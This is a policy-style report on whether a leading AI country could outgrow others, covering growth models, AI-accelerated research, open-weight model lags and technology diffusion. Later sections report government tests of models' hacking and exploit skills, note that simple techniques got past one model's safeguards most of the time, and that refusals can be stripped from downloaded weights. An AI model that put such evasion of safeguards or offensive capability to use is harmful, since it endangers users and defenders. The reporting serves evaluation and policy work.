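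Much of their disagreement depends on whether the leader sells its best models abroad during the burst. If it does, foreign firms can use them to copy at machine speed. Otherwise, those firms have to rely on people and older models.

The last objection is that forming a bloc to outgrow everyone else could set a precedent for splitting the bloc itself. Suppose 100 people each control an equal part of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and so on. Anyone who foresees this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson finds the objection interesting but weak, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc of countries together, and a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

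He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop copying. American firms would lose sales, and many Americans would dislike impoverishing friendly democracies. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power in Washington might also try it.

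On this account, an importing state's prospects depend more on whether the leader shuts it out than on how far behind it is. Japan would share in the growth if it were inside the bloc. A country outside would fall behind because the leader chose to exclude it, a policy the leader could reverse for a time.

Two extensions of the argument are more speculative. A country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by claiming the energy and materials of the solar system, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A single company might also outgrow the rest of the world's economy, though Davidson considers this unlikely. It would need a monopoly on frontier AI and then more physical capital than everyone else combined. If it started with $1 trillion of machinery, it would have to double that stock every month for nine months to pass the roughly $400 trillion that the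 rest of the world owns. It would also have to keep its own government from intervening during that time.

### Sytsma's model of two blocs

Sytsma drops the requirement that growth itself become explosive and asks when the gap between two economies widens. He calls a lead a *decisive economic advantage* if economic feedback keeps widening it until the follower cannot restore the balance. The term concerns resources, and he leaves open whether the leader could use them to compel obedience.

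The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in technology quality (Δx), deployment (Δz, how widely each uses AI in production), and hardware (Δh).

| Gap | Its change per year |
|---|---|
| Technology | φ + λ_x Δx + β min(Δz, Δh) |
| Deployment | ξ + ρ Δx + λ_z Δz − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0) |
| Hardware | ψ + μ Δy + λ_h Δh |

Each gap is a difference of logarithms, so zero means the two are level and 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much. The first term in each row (φ, ξ or ψ) is a head start that lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. The λ terms determine whether an existing gap shrinks through copying and competition (negative λ) or widens faster as it gets larger (positive λ).

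The remaining terms link the gaps to one another. The higher β is, the more the leader learns from wide use of its AI and the faster its technology improves. ρ measures how strongly better technology leads to wider use, and τ measures how strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment. μ measures how far the leader turns its higher income (Δy is the income gap) into more hardware.

Once the head start has faded, and if hardware is plentiful, a lead can grow even when both λ terms are negative. It does so if

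β × ρ > λ_x × λ_z

The left side measures how strongly use improves technology and better technology increases use. The right side measures the strength of the forces that close the gaps. Suppose λ_x and λ_z are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the gaps shrink by about 10 per cent a year. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the gaps widen by about 10 per cent a year.

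That small difference has a large effect over time. If the leader starts about 1.5 times as rich as the follower, with equal gaps in technology and deployment and with investment that responds quickly, then after 20 years it is 1.06 times as rich in the first case and 19 times as rich in the second.

When hardware is scarce, wide use depends on having the chips, so a lead reinforces itself through investment. Higher income buys hardware, hardware allows more use, and use improves the technology. The lead then grows if β × μ > λ_x × (λ_h + μ). Sytsma lets μ vary from 0.003 to 0.1, which roughly corresponds to spending 0.3 to 10 per cent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. With λ_x and λ_h at −0.2, spending on a wartime scale, at 10 per cent of GDP, would make the lead grow whenever β exceeded 0.2. Sytsma puts worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025 at only a few tenths of a per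 cent of GDP. Even at 1 per cent, β would have to exceed 3.8, and the highest value he allows is 1. Reinvestment alone therefore looks too weak to entrench a lead unless spending rises several times over.

In the model, when hardware is plentiful, slow capital markets delay the effect of a technology gap on incomes, but they do not change whether the follower falls further behind in technology.

### The simulations and their inputs

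Since nobody knows the true values of the model's parameters, Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years in each run. He split the runs into eight groups by the length of the head start and the speed of investment. Depending on the group, about 20 to 24 per cent of runs converged, and between 39 and 62 per cent reached a hundredfold income gap, comparable to the gap in income per person today between the United States and some of the poorest countries. The other runs were formally diverging, but so slowly that the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich after 20 years.

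A longer head start mainly widened the gap in runs that did not converge, and hardly affected how many did. With fast investment, the share that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46 per cent after a three-month head start to 62 per cent after a two-year one.

Technology was self-reinforcing (a positive λ_x) in 96 per cent of the hundredfold cases, and these cases took about ten years on average to reach that level. The hardware loop produced all but two of the other 82. The loop between use and technology was rarely enough on its own because a shortage of chips soon limited wider use.

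These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for λ_x, so they should not be read as probabilities. He drew λ_x evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which means 62.5 per cent of the draws assume that technology feeds itself, and every such run diverges by construction. He says the results are not forecasts. His counts allow a rough correction. About 2,500 runs should have had a positive λ_x, and 1,942 of them, or 78 per cent, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so runs, only 82, or about 5 per cent, reached that gap, and more than half converged. If the chance that technology feeds itself is one in ten, and the other ranges are right, a hundredfold gap should occur in about 13 per cent of cases.

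The two ends of the range for λ_x also have very different support. The lower end comes from studies of how quickly past research loses value, typically about 15 per cent a year. For the upper end, Sytsma assumed that only the leader automates AI research, which makes its software progress four times as fast. He also assumed that half of software progress matters for technology quality and that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying. The result is 0.53, which he rounded to 0.5. No measurement supports the figure of a quarter, although how much of the speed-up survives copying is the question in dispute.

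Another problem is that the calculation yields a constant difference in growth rates, which would widen the logarithmic gap by the same amount each year, but Sytsma treats it as a compounding rate, so that a larger gap grows faster. The two methods widen the gap at the same rate only when the leader is about 2.7 times ahead.

The ranges for β and ρ also favour divergence. Both run from 0 to 1, and Sytsma says they have no empirical precedent. If hardware were plentiful, about two-thirds of the draws for β and ρ would meet the condition for a growing lead, even with the strongest closing forces he allows.

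Sytsma also tested whether a follower could still respond after the leader had become five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's hardware and supply chains and slows its technology. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and procurement rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented within the 20 years.

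| Policy | Strength | Technology feeds itself | It does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Strong denial prevented about a quarter of the self-feeding cases if the follower applied it early enough. The figures in the last column are less certain because they come from only about 80 runs. Few countries could attempt denial, since it requires control over something the leader needs. Containment depends on third countries refusing the leader's AI. Its weak results suggest that importing states could do little to change the race by choosing one supplier over another.

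Three assumptions limit what we can learn from the model about importing states. The first is that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so more AI always means proportionally more effective labour. According to an appendix, while people still do much of the work, a gap in AI use could produce either a larger or a smaller income gap, depending on how much AI each side already uses. The assumption therefore makes the timing and size of the results unreliable, but does not clearly bias them in one direction.

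The model also has only two blocs, a leader and a follower. The follower develops its own AI, so it resembles China much more than Brazil or Kenya. Most importing states have no frontier developers that could fall behind, and what matters to them is the quality of the AI they can buy.

The model's most important omission is trade. Neither bloc sells AI to the other, and the model represents copying only as a number. Sytsma notes that if the leader exported AI-intensive products, both sides might gain and the follower might have less reason to develop its own. An importing state could then grow richer in absolute terms while becoming more dependent, which the model cannot represent.

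Neither Davidson nor Sytsma models a rival that attacks. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the race between the United States and China as a game in which each side can cooperate or sabotage the other. Mutual cooperation gives the highest growth, but each side does better by choosing sabotage, whether or not the other cooperates, so both do. If that is right, a leader might not get 10 or 20 undisturbed years to compound its advantage. Sabotage would also hurt countries that are not players in the game but rely on the same data centres and chip factories.

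### How far AI already speeds up AI research

Technology feeds itself in Sytsma's sense only if AI speeds up AI research, the speed-up leads to further speed-ups, and the leader gains more from this than its followers do. There is good evidence for the first condition, mixed evidence for the second and very little for the third.

AI now does much of the work at leading laboratories. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026, AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose their own ideas. People still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that no AI system could yet design its own successor without human help, but that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about the direction of routine work.

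The best estimate of how much AI speeds up AI development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

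Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that the report appeared two weeks before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. METR took no payment for the work. A doubling of speed is plausible on this evidence, though the figure comes from one company in one year.

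Whether the speed-up will compound is much less clear. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if it compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a year of doubled speed could also come from a one-off improvement in tools.

Economists often frame the question using r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each round of automated research produces gains faster than the last. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research. It concludes that gains from automation have not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it.

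Those estimates might not hold if researchers run short of something AI cannot supply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers human labour, data and several uses of compute as possible bottlenecks, and compute for experiments is a serious candidate. The limited data suggest that software alone could not drive an explosion if experiments had to grow in step with the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. A compute bottleneck would weaken the feedback from better technology to further technological progress, but it would also protect the American lead, because the United States owns most of the chips.

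*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can make better use of scarce experiments. On eight research tasks, a model or a human expert chose each experiment and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing as the best expert attempt on each task (95 per cent interval: 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

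Other results in the same study point to slower progress. The quality of the final solutions, ignoring how much computing they took, doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, as happens in real research, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. No model produced an idea with a component new to the literature, but neither did the human experts, so the tasks probably left little room for invention.

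Jaffe and Sherburn attribute most of the models' progress to better tuning and moderately difficult adaptations of known methods, and they warn that progress may slow if further gains require new ideas. In trials published in July 2026, AI agents could do the engineering in AI research but struggled with other critical parts, and a second model failed in the same ways. If new ideas still come mainly from people, followers can learn of them from papers, products and staff who change jobs.

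The third condition matters most for other countries, and nobody has measured it well. λ_x describes a gap between two sides, so doubling the speed of research at Anthropic does not widen the gap if its followers speed up equally. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The drop may mean that other developers are speeding up less than Anthropic, but METR also considered it possible that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks. Replacing the fourfold speed-up in Sytsma's formula with 1.9 lowers the result from 0.53 to 0.16, and this still assumes that followers get no help from AI.

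Faster progress can widen the gap between what the leader's and the follower's models can do, even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and advances both by its own research and by copying, with the lag measured as the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. If METR's estimate is right and progress elsewhere matches it, a six-month lag now covers as much improvement as an eleven-month lag did before.

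For now, followers can rent much of the same help. Opus 5.5 is on general sale, and in the *TasteVal* tests it cost about $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. A laboratory in Seoul or Paris that is short of chips can use it to get by with fewer, unless the model refuses the work, as it did on one of the eight tasks. Fewer laboratories would have this help if producers kept their best research models to themselves or their governments restricted sales. Producers already guard the methods behind the speed-up. Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

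## How quickly AI capability reaches countries that do not produce it

Producers guard their best methods, but no laboratory has yet kept a major advance to itself for long. In a memo leaked in 2023, a Google employee wrote that the company had "no moat" around its language models and that OpenAI had none either. Woodward and Rogoyski take this to mean that nothing fundamental stops one laboratory from overtaking another. If the same is true between countries, importing states have much less to fear, because even if the leader stayed ahead, other countries would soon have what it has now.

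### How capability spreads

Reading published research is the cheapest way to catch up. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, in a 2017 paper. Laboratories publish less today, but competitors can also learn methods from their products. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance and sells it, and the others work out what changed and reproduce it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers. An open-weight model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek matched it on the paper's set of tests 8.5 months later.

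Published methods help only developers who have the compute and engineers to use them. Open weights require much less of both, because the publisher has already trained the model. A ministry in Hanoi can download a model on the same day as a bank in Beijing and adapt it to Vietnamese. But the ministry cannot learn from the weights how to build the next model, because developers usually keep their training data and much of their code private.

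*Distillation* means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and programming tasks, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to predict them token by token. It pays for the answers but not for the trial and error that went into developing the stronger model. A million answers of 5,000 tokens each come to 5 billion tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so the set would cost $50,000, plus a smaller sum for the questions. American laboratories forbid distillation in their terms of service, but copiers are hard to distinguish from customers who use the model heavily. In the scenario that Winter-Levy and his co-authors consider most dangerous for middle powers, the laboratories find a way to stop distillation.

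Researchers also take unpublished knowledge with them when they change jobs, such as which experiments failed and how to rescue a failing training run. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor. In 2023 researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral in Paris, and within months it had published one of the best open-weight models of the time. But researchers also move to the countries that lead in AI. The United States and China already have a large share of the top researchers, and anyone who wants to train frontier models has to go where the chips are.

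### The falling cost of a fixed capability

As training methods improve, a given level of capability takes less compute to reach. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the requirement halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. If the first developer needed C₀ operations, a developer who starts t months later needs

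C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

If the computing needed to match a given model halves about every eight months, it falls to 35 per cent of the original after one year and an eighth after two. South Korea's A.X K1 was trained with about a 470th of the computing used for GPT-6 Astra. A 470-fold fall takes almost nine halvings, or about six years, so a training run of the Korean size would reach Astra's level in about 2032. At the two ends of the interval for the halving time, it would take just under four years or more than ten.

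In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and different co-authors found faster progress, though broadly in line with the earlier figure. But in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued that most past gains came from methods that help mainly at large scale, and that small models have improved much more slowly. If they are right, the eight-month figure is too optimistic for a country with little compute.

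A follower whose budget grows as fast as the leader's does better than the Korean example suggests. Training compute grows about 4.3-fold a year, and an eight-month halving time makes each operation 2.8 times as productive each year. Together they raise effective compute about 12-fold a year. If the leader has R times the follower's compute and both use the same methods, then

lag in years = log R / log 12

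The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, which by this formula should put Chinese developers more than nine months behind. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind on general tests, the lag expected of a developer with half the leader's compute. Chinese laboratories may be putting an unusually large share of their chips into single training runs, or distillation may be making up some of the difference. The tests may also overstate how capable the Chinese models are.

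### Measured lags

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between each major open-weight model's release for download and the earlier date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score. The scores come from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI of Beijing, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. A model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it, so by 3 December Kimi, then the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on that date.

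Ergo, an American model, scores the same on this index as Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that the US government withdrew from foreigners in June. Less than six months later, anyone abroad could download Ergo.

Other researchers have used different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several of Epoch's own measurements, including one of how well models understand photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese firm Z.ai released in June 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model's hacking skills on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, as reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is the source for Epoch's separate index of cyber security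 skills. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public benchmarks with results on eight whose questions are secret.

| Source | What it compared | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days (Chinese), 177 days (American) |
| Epoch AI | General index, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General tests of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
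| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking tests of GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber security index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The lag tends to be longer on specialised or secret tests. Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can build practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, and a model trained on them will do better on the benchmark than in actual use. Three months is therefore probably too short an estimate of the lag on unfamiliar work. The cyber security figures are also uncertain, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some scores on Epoch's index rest on only a few tests. Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, scores 160 on that index, between two OpenAI models from March and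 April.

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it at nearly 10 months in December 2024 and 2 to 3.5 months by mid-2026. AISI found that the gap in hacking skills, which was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, had since narrowed. Epoch's general measure rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in the first part of 2026. Cloutier and colleagues find that in each new era of AI development, open models catch up in half the time they took in the previous one. But they have data on only three eras, and they measure how long open models take to match the first closed model of each era. By then, closed developers have usually released several better models.

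### The Kimi K3 assessment

An average lag can hide tasks that an open model cannot do at all. A week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a preliminary assessment of its hacking skills. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. The model earns partial credit for steps such as reproducing a crash. The last step is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 per cent, but it did not achieve code execution on any of the tasks. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

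The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven of ten attempts, and the leading American models reached step 28.5 on average.

Both comparisons overstate what ordinary customers can do with the closed models, because the testers switched off the safeguards that normally block such requests. The simulated network also had no defenders and was built with a route for the attacker. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the tasks.

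The Decoder suggested that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, might explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. This is plausible because closed models refuse many requests for exploits, which leaves few examples to learn from. If so, the obstacle did not last long. In August Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 and reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4 per cent, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). In an analysis for Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete exploits on its own. Anthropic had announced the first model with that ability, Claude Mythos Preview, five months earlier.

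Independent testers have found much the same as Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in stressing the dangers of open models. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 each. The security firm Irregular gave it a harder test of 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model, though behind the leading closed ones.

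### The frontier premium

Unlike a lag in months, the frontier premium measures how much worse a cheap or open alternative is for a buyer than a frontier model, in either capability or value.

The premium was small in scores and prices in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's current index with 58 points, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, and three other leading closed models scored 53. Willison notes that Opus 5.5 cost twice as much per token as Kimi. But the premium changes with every release. About a week after Moonshot released Kimi's weights, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch's index.

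When a job has many steps, a slightly more reliable model can be much more valuable. Suppose one model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and another 97 per cent, and a single mistake ruins the job. The first model would complete a 20-step job 82 per cent of the time and the second 54 per cent. For a 100-step job, the figures are 37 and 5 per cent. Real agents can detect and correct some of their mistakes, which reduces the effect.

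Customer spending suggests that the premium for closed models is real but limited to some kinds of work. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's sales have passed $65 billion a year, even though cheaper open models are available. They scored Kimi K3 above Claude Fable 5 on their own tests but still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it. When Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, the closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while the open models struggled even with those.

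Open models are also widely used commercially. Fireworks, a company that runs them for customers, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for programmers handled at the end of March. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects open models to take a growing share of repetitive automation. The newsletter also argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and that open models then make those tasks cheap. For example, on tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, an open model released four months later.

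### When a few months matter

A lag of three to six months does not matter for much of what a government or company does. A model that translates letters, summarises case files or answers questions about parking permits well today will still do so after a better one appears. Organisations also take far longer than six months to change how they work, so slow adoption usually holds them back more than an older model does. Stanford FSI notes that many governments have yet to work out which of their uses need frontier models and which need only "good enough" AI.

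A short lag matters most in contests, where a model's value depends on what the opponent has. AISI treats the lag in hacking skills as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A country outside such a programme benefits when suppliers fix shared software, but it cannot examine its own systems with a model that strong until a similar open model is released, and attackers get that model on the same day.

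The published lags also start from the day a closed model goes on sale, but its developer has it earlier. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before Anthropic released Fable, the more limited public version. Adding 114 days to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag would put people who download weights almost seven months behind a leading laboratory. This is more of an upper estimate, because Moonshot also has its models before it publishes them. The added delay matters chiefly if a laboratory's most valuable use of a model is internal research on the next one, or if its government gets access before anyone else.

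Each month of lag also costs a follower more if progress at the frontier has sped up.

### A model for one office or for a whole economy

The number of chips a country needs to run a downloaded model depends on how many people use it and for what. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at half a byte each. That would fill the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips, and answering queries takes additional memory. A ministry or university can afford that. Smaller models can meet more modest needs. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched frontier models from a year earlier or less.

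Suppose a country wants to serve its 20 million office workers with a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token. At two operations per parameter, each token takes 10¹¹ operations. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it achieves a fifth of that in service, it produces 2,000 tokens a second.

| Use per worker per day | Tokens per day, whole country | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
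| 100 short answers (100,000 tokens) | 2 trillion | About 12,000 |
| AI agents working through the day (10 million tokens) | 200 trillion | About 1.2 million |

Most middle powers could supply the computing power for the first line. The second would take about as much as Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, and more during busy hours. Better chips and smaller models will lower both figures, but running agents will still take a hundred times as much computing power as chatting. So the more work a country hands over to AI, the less useful the free weights are to it without imported chips.

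Even the developer of a model can run short of computing capacity. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, demand exceeded its capacity and it stopped taking new subscriptions, according to Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Most importing states have even less compute, and many would run a Chinese model in an American firm's data centre. They could then easily change the model, but not the firm hosting it.

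### Will developers keep publishing weights?

The supply of strong open-weight models depends on a few companies, and the leading publishers have already changed once. Meta and other American firms pioneered releasing open weights, and Chinese firms such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that, as a hedge, open weights are more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume.

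Moonshot's shortage of chips helps explain why it gives away an expensive product. Publishing Kimi's weights lets other firms run the model on their own machines. This spreads Kimi far beyond what Moonshot could serve and helps Moonshot compete with American companies that keep their weights private. Moonshot would have less reason to publish the weights if it had enough chips to meet customer demand itself. Interconnects argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because developers need revenue to pay for the next model.

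Companies can also restrict access to their models gradually. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a paid service 12 days before it released the weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and then published them under the permissive MIT licence. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 came with a custom licence, which leaves Moonshot some legal control over how others use it. If such delays grew from two weeks to six months, the lag for importing states would roughly triple without any company abandoning open weights.

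The Chinese government has so far not restricted open-source releases, but it is building the means to do so. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights still came out three weeks later. But the exemption would not cover future models, and officials could refuse even a simplified licence. Beijing would have most reason to refuse one if a Chinese model took a clear lead or gave foreigners a dangerous military capability.

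In the United States, the debate is about whether to resist Chinese open models. *Red Lines* (2026) calls advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to national security and counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems. After GLM-5.3 appeared, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with near-frontier hacking skills. His colleague Dean Ball has argued that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI would lose sales in such a world, but that does not settle whether Brockman and Ball are right about the risks.

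In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models were so close to the frontier that restricting closed ones no longer made much sense. Test results in July showed that this was premature, at least for exploits, though by September his claim was closer to being right.

American policy has favoured publishing model weights. The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published ones, and the Trump administration dropped the rule that May. If Washington turned against Chinese open models, it could forbid American cloud firms to host them or make buyers of American chips promise not to run them, but it could not delete copies abroad. Either step would hurt importing states more than China, because many of them rely on American data centres and chips.

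Any such policy would affect only future releases and where people run existing ones. Once others have downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer monitor how they use the model, ban an abusive user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the product. Users can remove the refusals added in training, often easily, and share the altered copy. Even without such changes, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in Anthropic's tests. An importing state that has downloaded the weights is also protected from its supplier, which cannot withdraw them.

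## Whether using AI well matters more than producing it

If importing states can rent or download a good model within months of its first appearance, how they use it may matter more than who built it. Segal reports that governments of middle powers hope adoption will count for at least as much as innovation. Song and colleagues argue that states slow to deploy AI will fall behind because they fail to turn the AI available to them into public value, not because they lack frontier models.

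Premise 1, that AI becomes a main input to wealth, government and force, does not settle which countries gain most from it. Steam power and electricity were also main inputs to national power, and political scientists still disagree about whether the countries that produced them gained more than the countries that used them best.

### Ding's theory

The older answer is *leading-sector theory*. A country that pioneers a fast-growing industry has few competitors at first, so it earns high profits abroad and can spend them on research and armed forces. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who wrote that great powers became dominant "through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". If the theory is right, AI favours the United States and China.

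Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University disputes this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies *general-purpose technologies*, which nearly every industry can use and which keep improving for decades. He argues that the advantage goes to the country that spreads such a technology through its whole economy, wherever the technology originated. He calls this widespread adoption "diffusion".

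A small productivity gain across much of the economy can raise national output more than a large gain in one industry. If an industry that makes up 3 per cent of the economy doubles its productivity, output rises by about 3 per cent. If a technology makes 60 per cent of the economy 10 per cent more productive, output rises by 6 per cent. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding says that technologies have an effect only once they reach their potential users, and that electricity's potential users worked in almost every sector.

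Adoption on that scale is slow. The economic historian Paul David described how factories adopted electric motors in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with one large motor gained little. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor, because they could arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of the power for American factory machinery in 1900 and more than half by 1920, nearly four decades after Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station.

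Such a delay gives other countries time to learn the technology. Ding thinks that they then need many people who can adapt it to particular trades, and that having many competent engineers matters more than having a few brilliant ones. Engineering schools, technical standards, and ties between universities and firms help produce competent engineers.

Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. During the first, from about 1780 to 1840, France had excellent science and trained an engineering elite at the École Polytechnique. Britain had many more mechanics who could build and repair machines, and they passed on their skills through apprenticeships and mechanics' institutes. Ding emphasises the use of machinery across many trades, rather than the cotton industry that leading-sector theorists focus on. He argues that Britain pulled ahead in productivity only decades after the famous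 inventions.

Around 1900 Germany led the world in science. Germans won fourteen science Nobel prizes up to 1914 and Americans won two, and German firms made nearly 90 per cent of the world's synthetic dyes. But the United States became the leading economy. In Ding's account, American firms took machine tools and interchangeable parts from gun-making and used them to make sewing machines, bicycles and cars, while new colleges trained many mechanical engineers and engineers agreed on standard screw threads.

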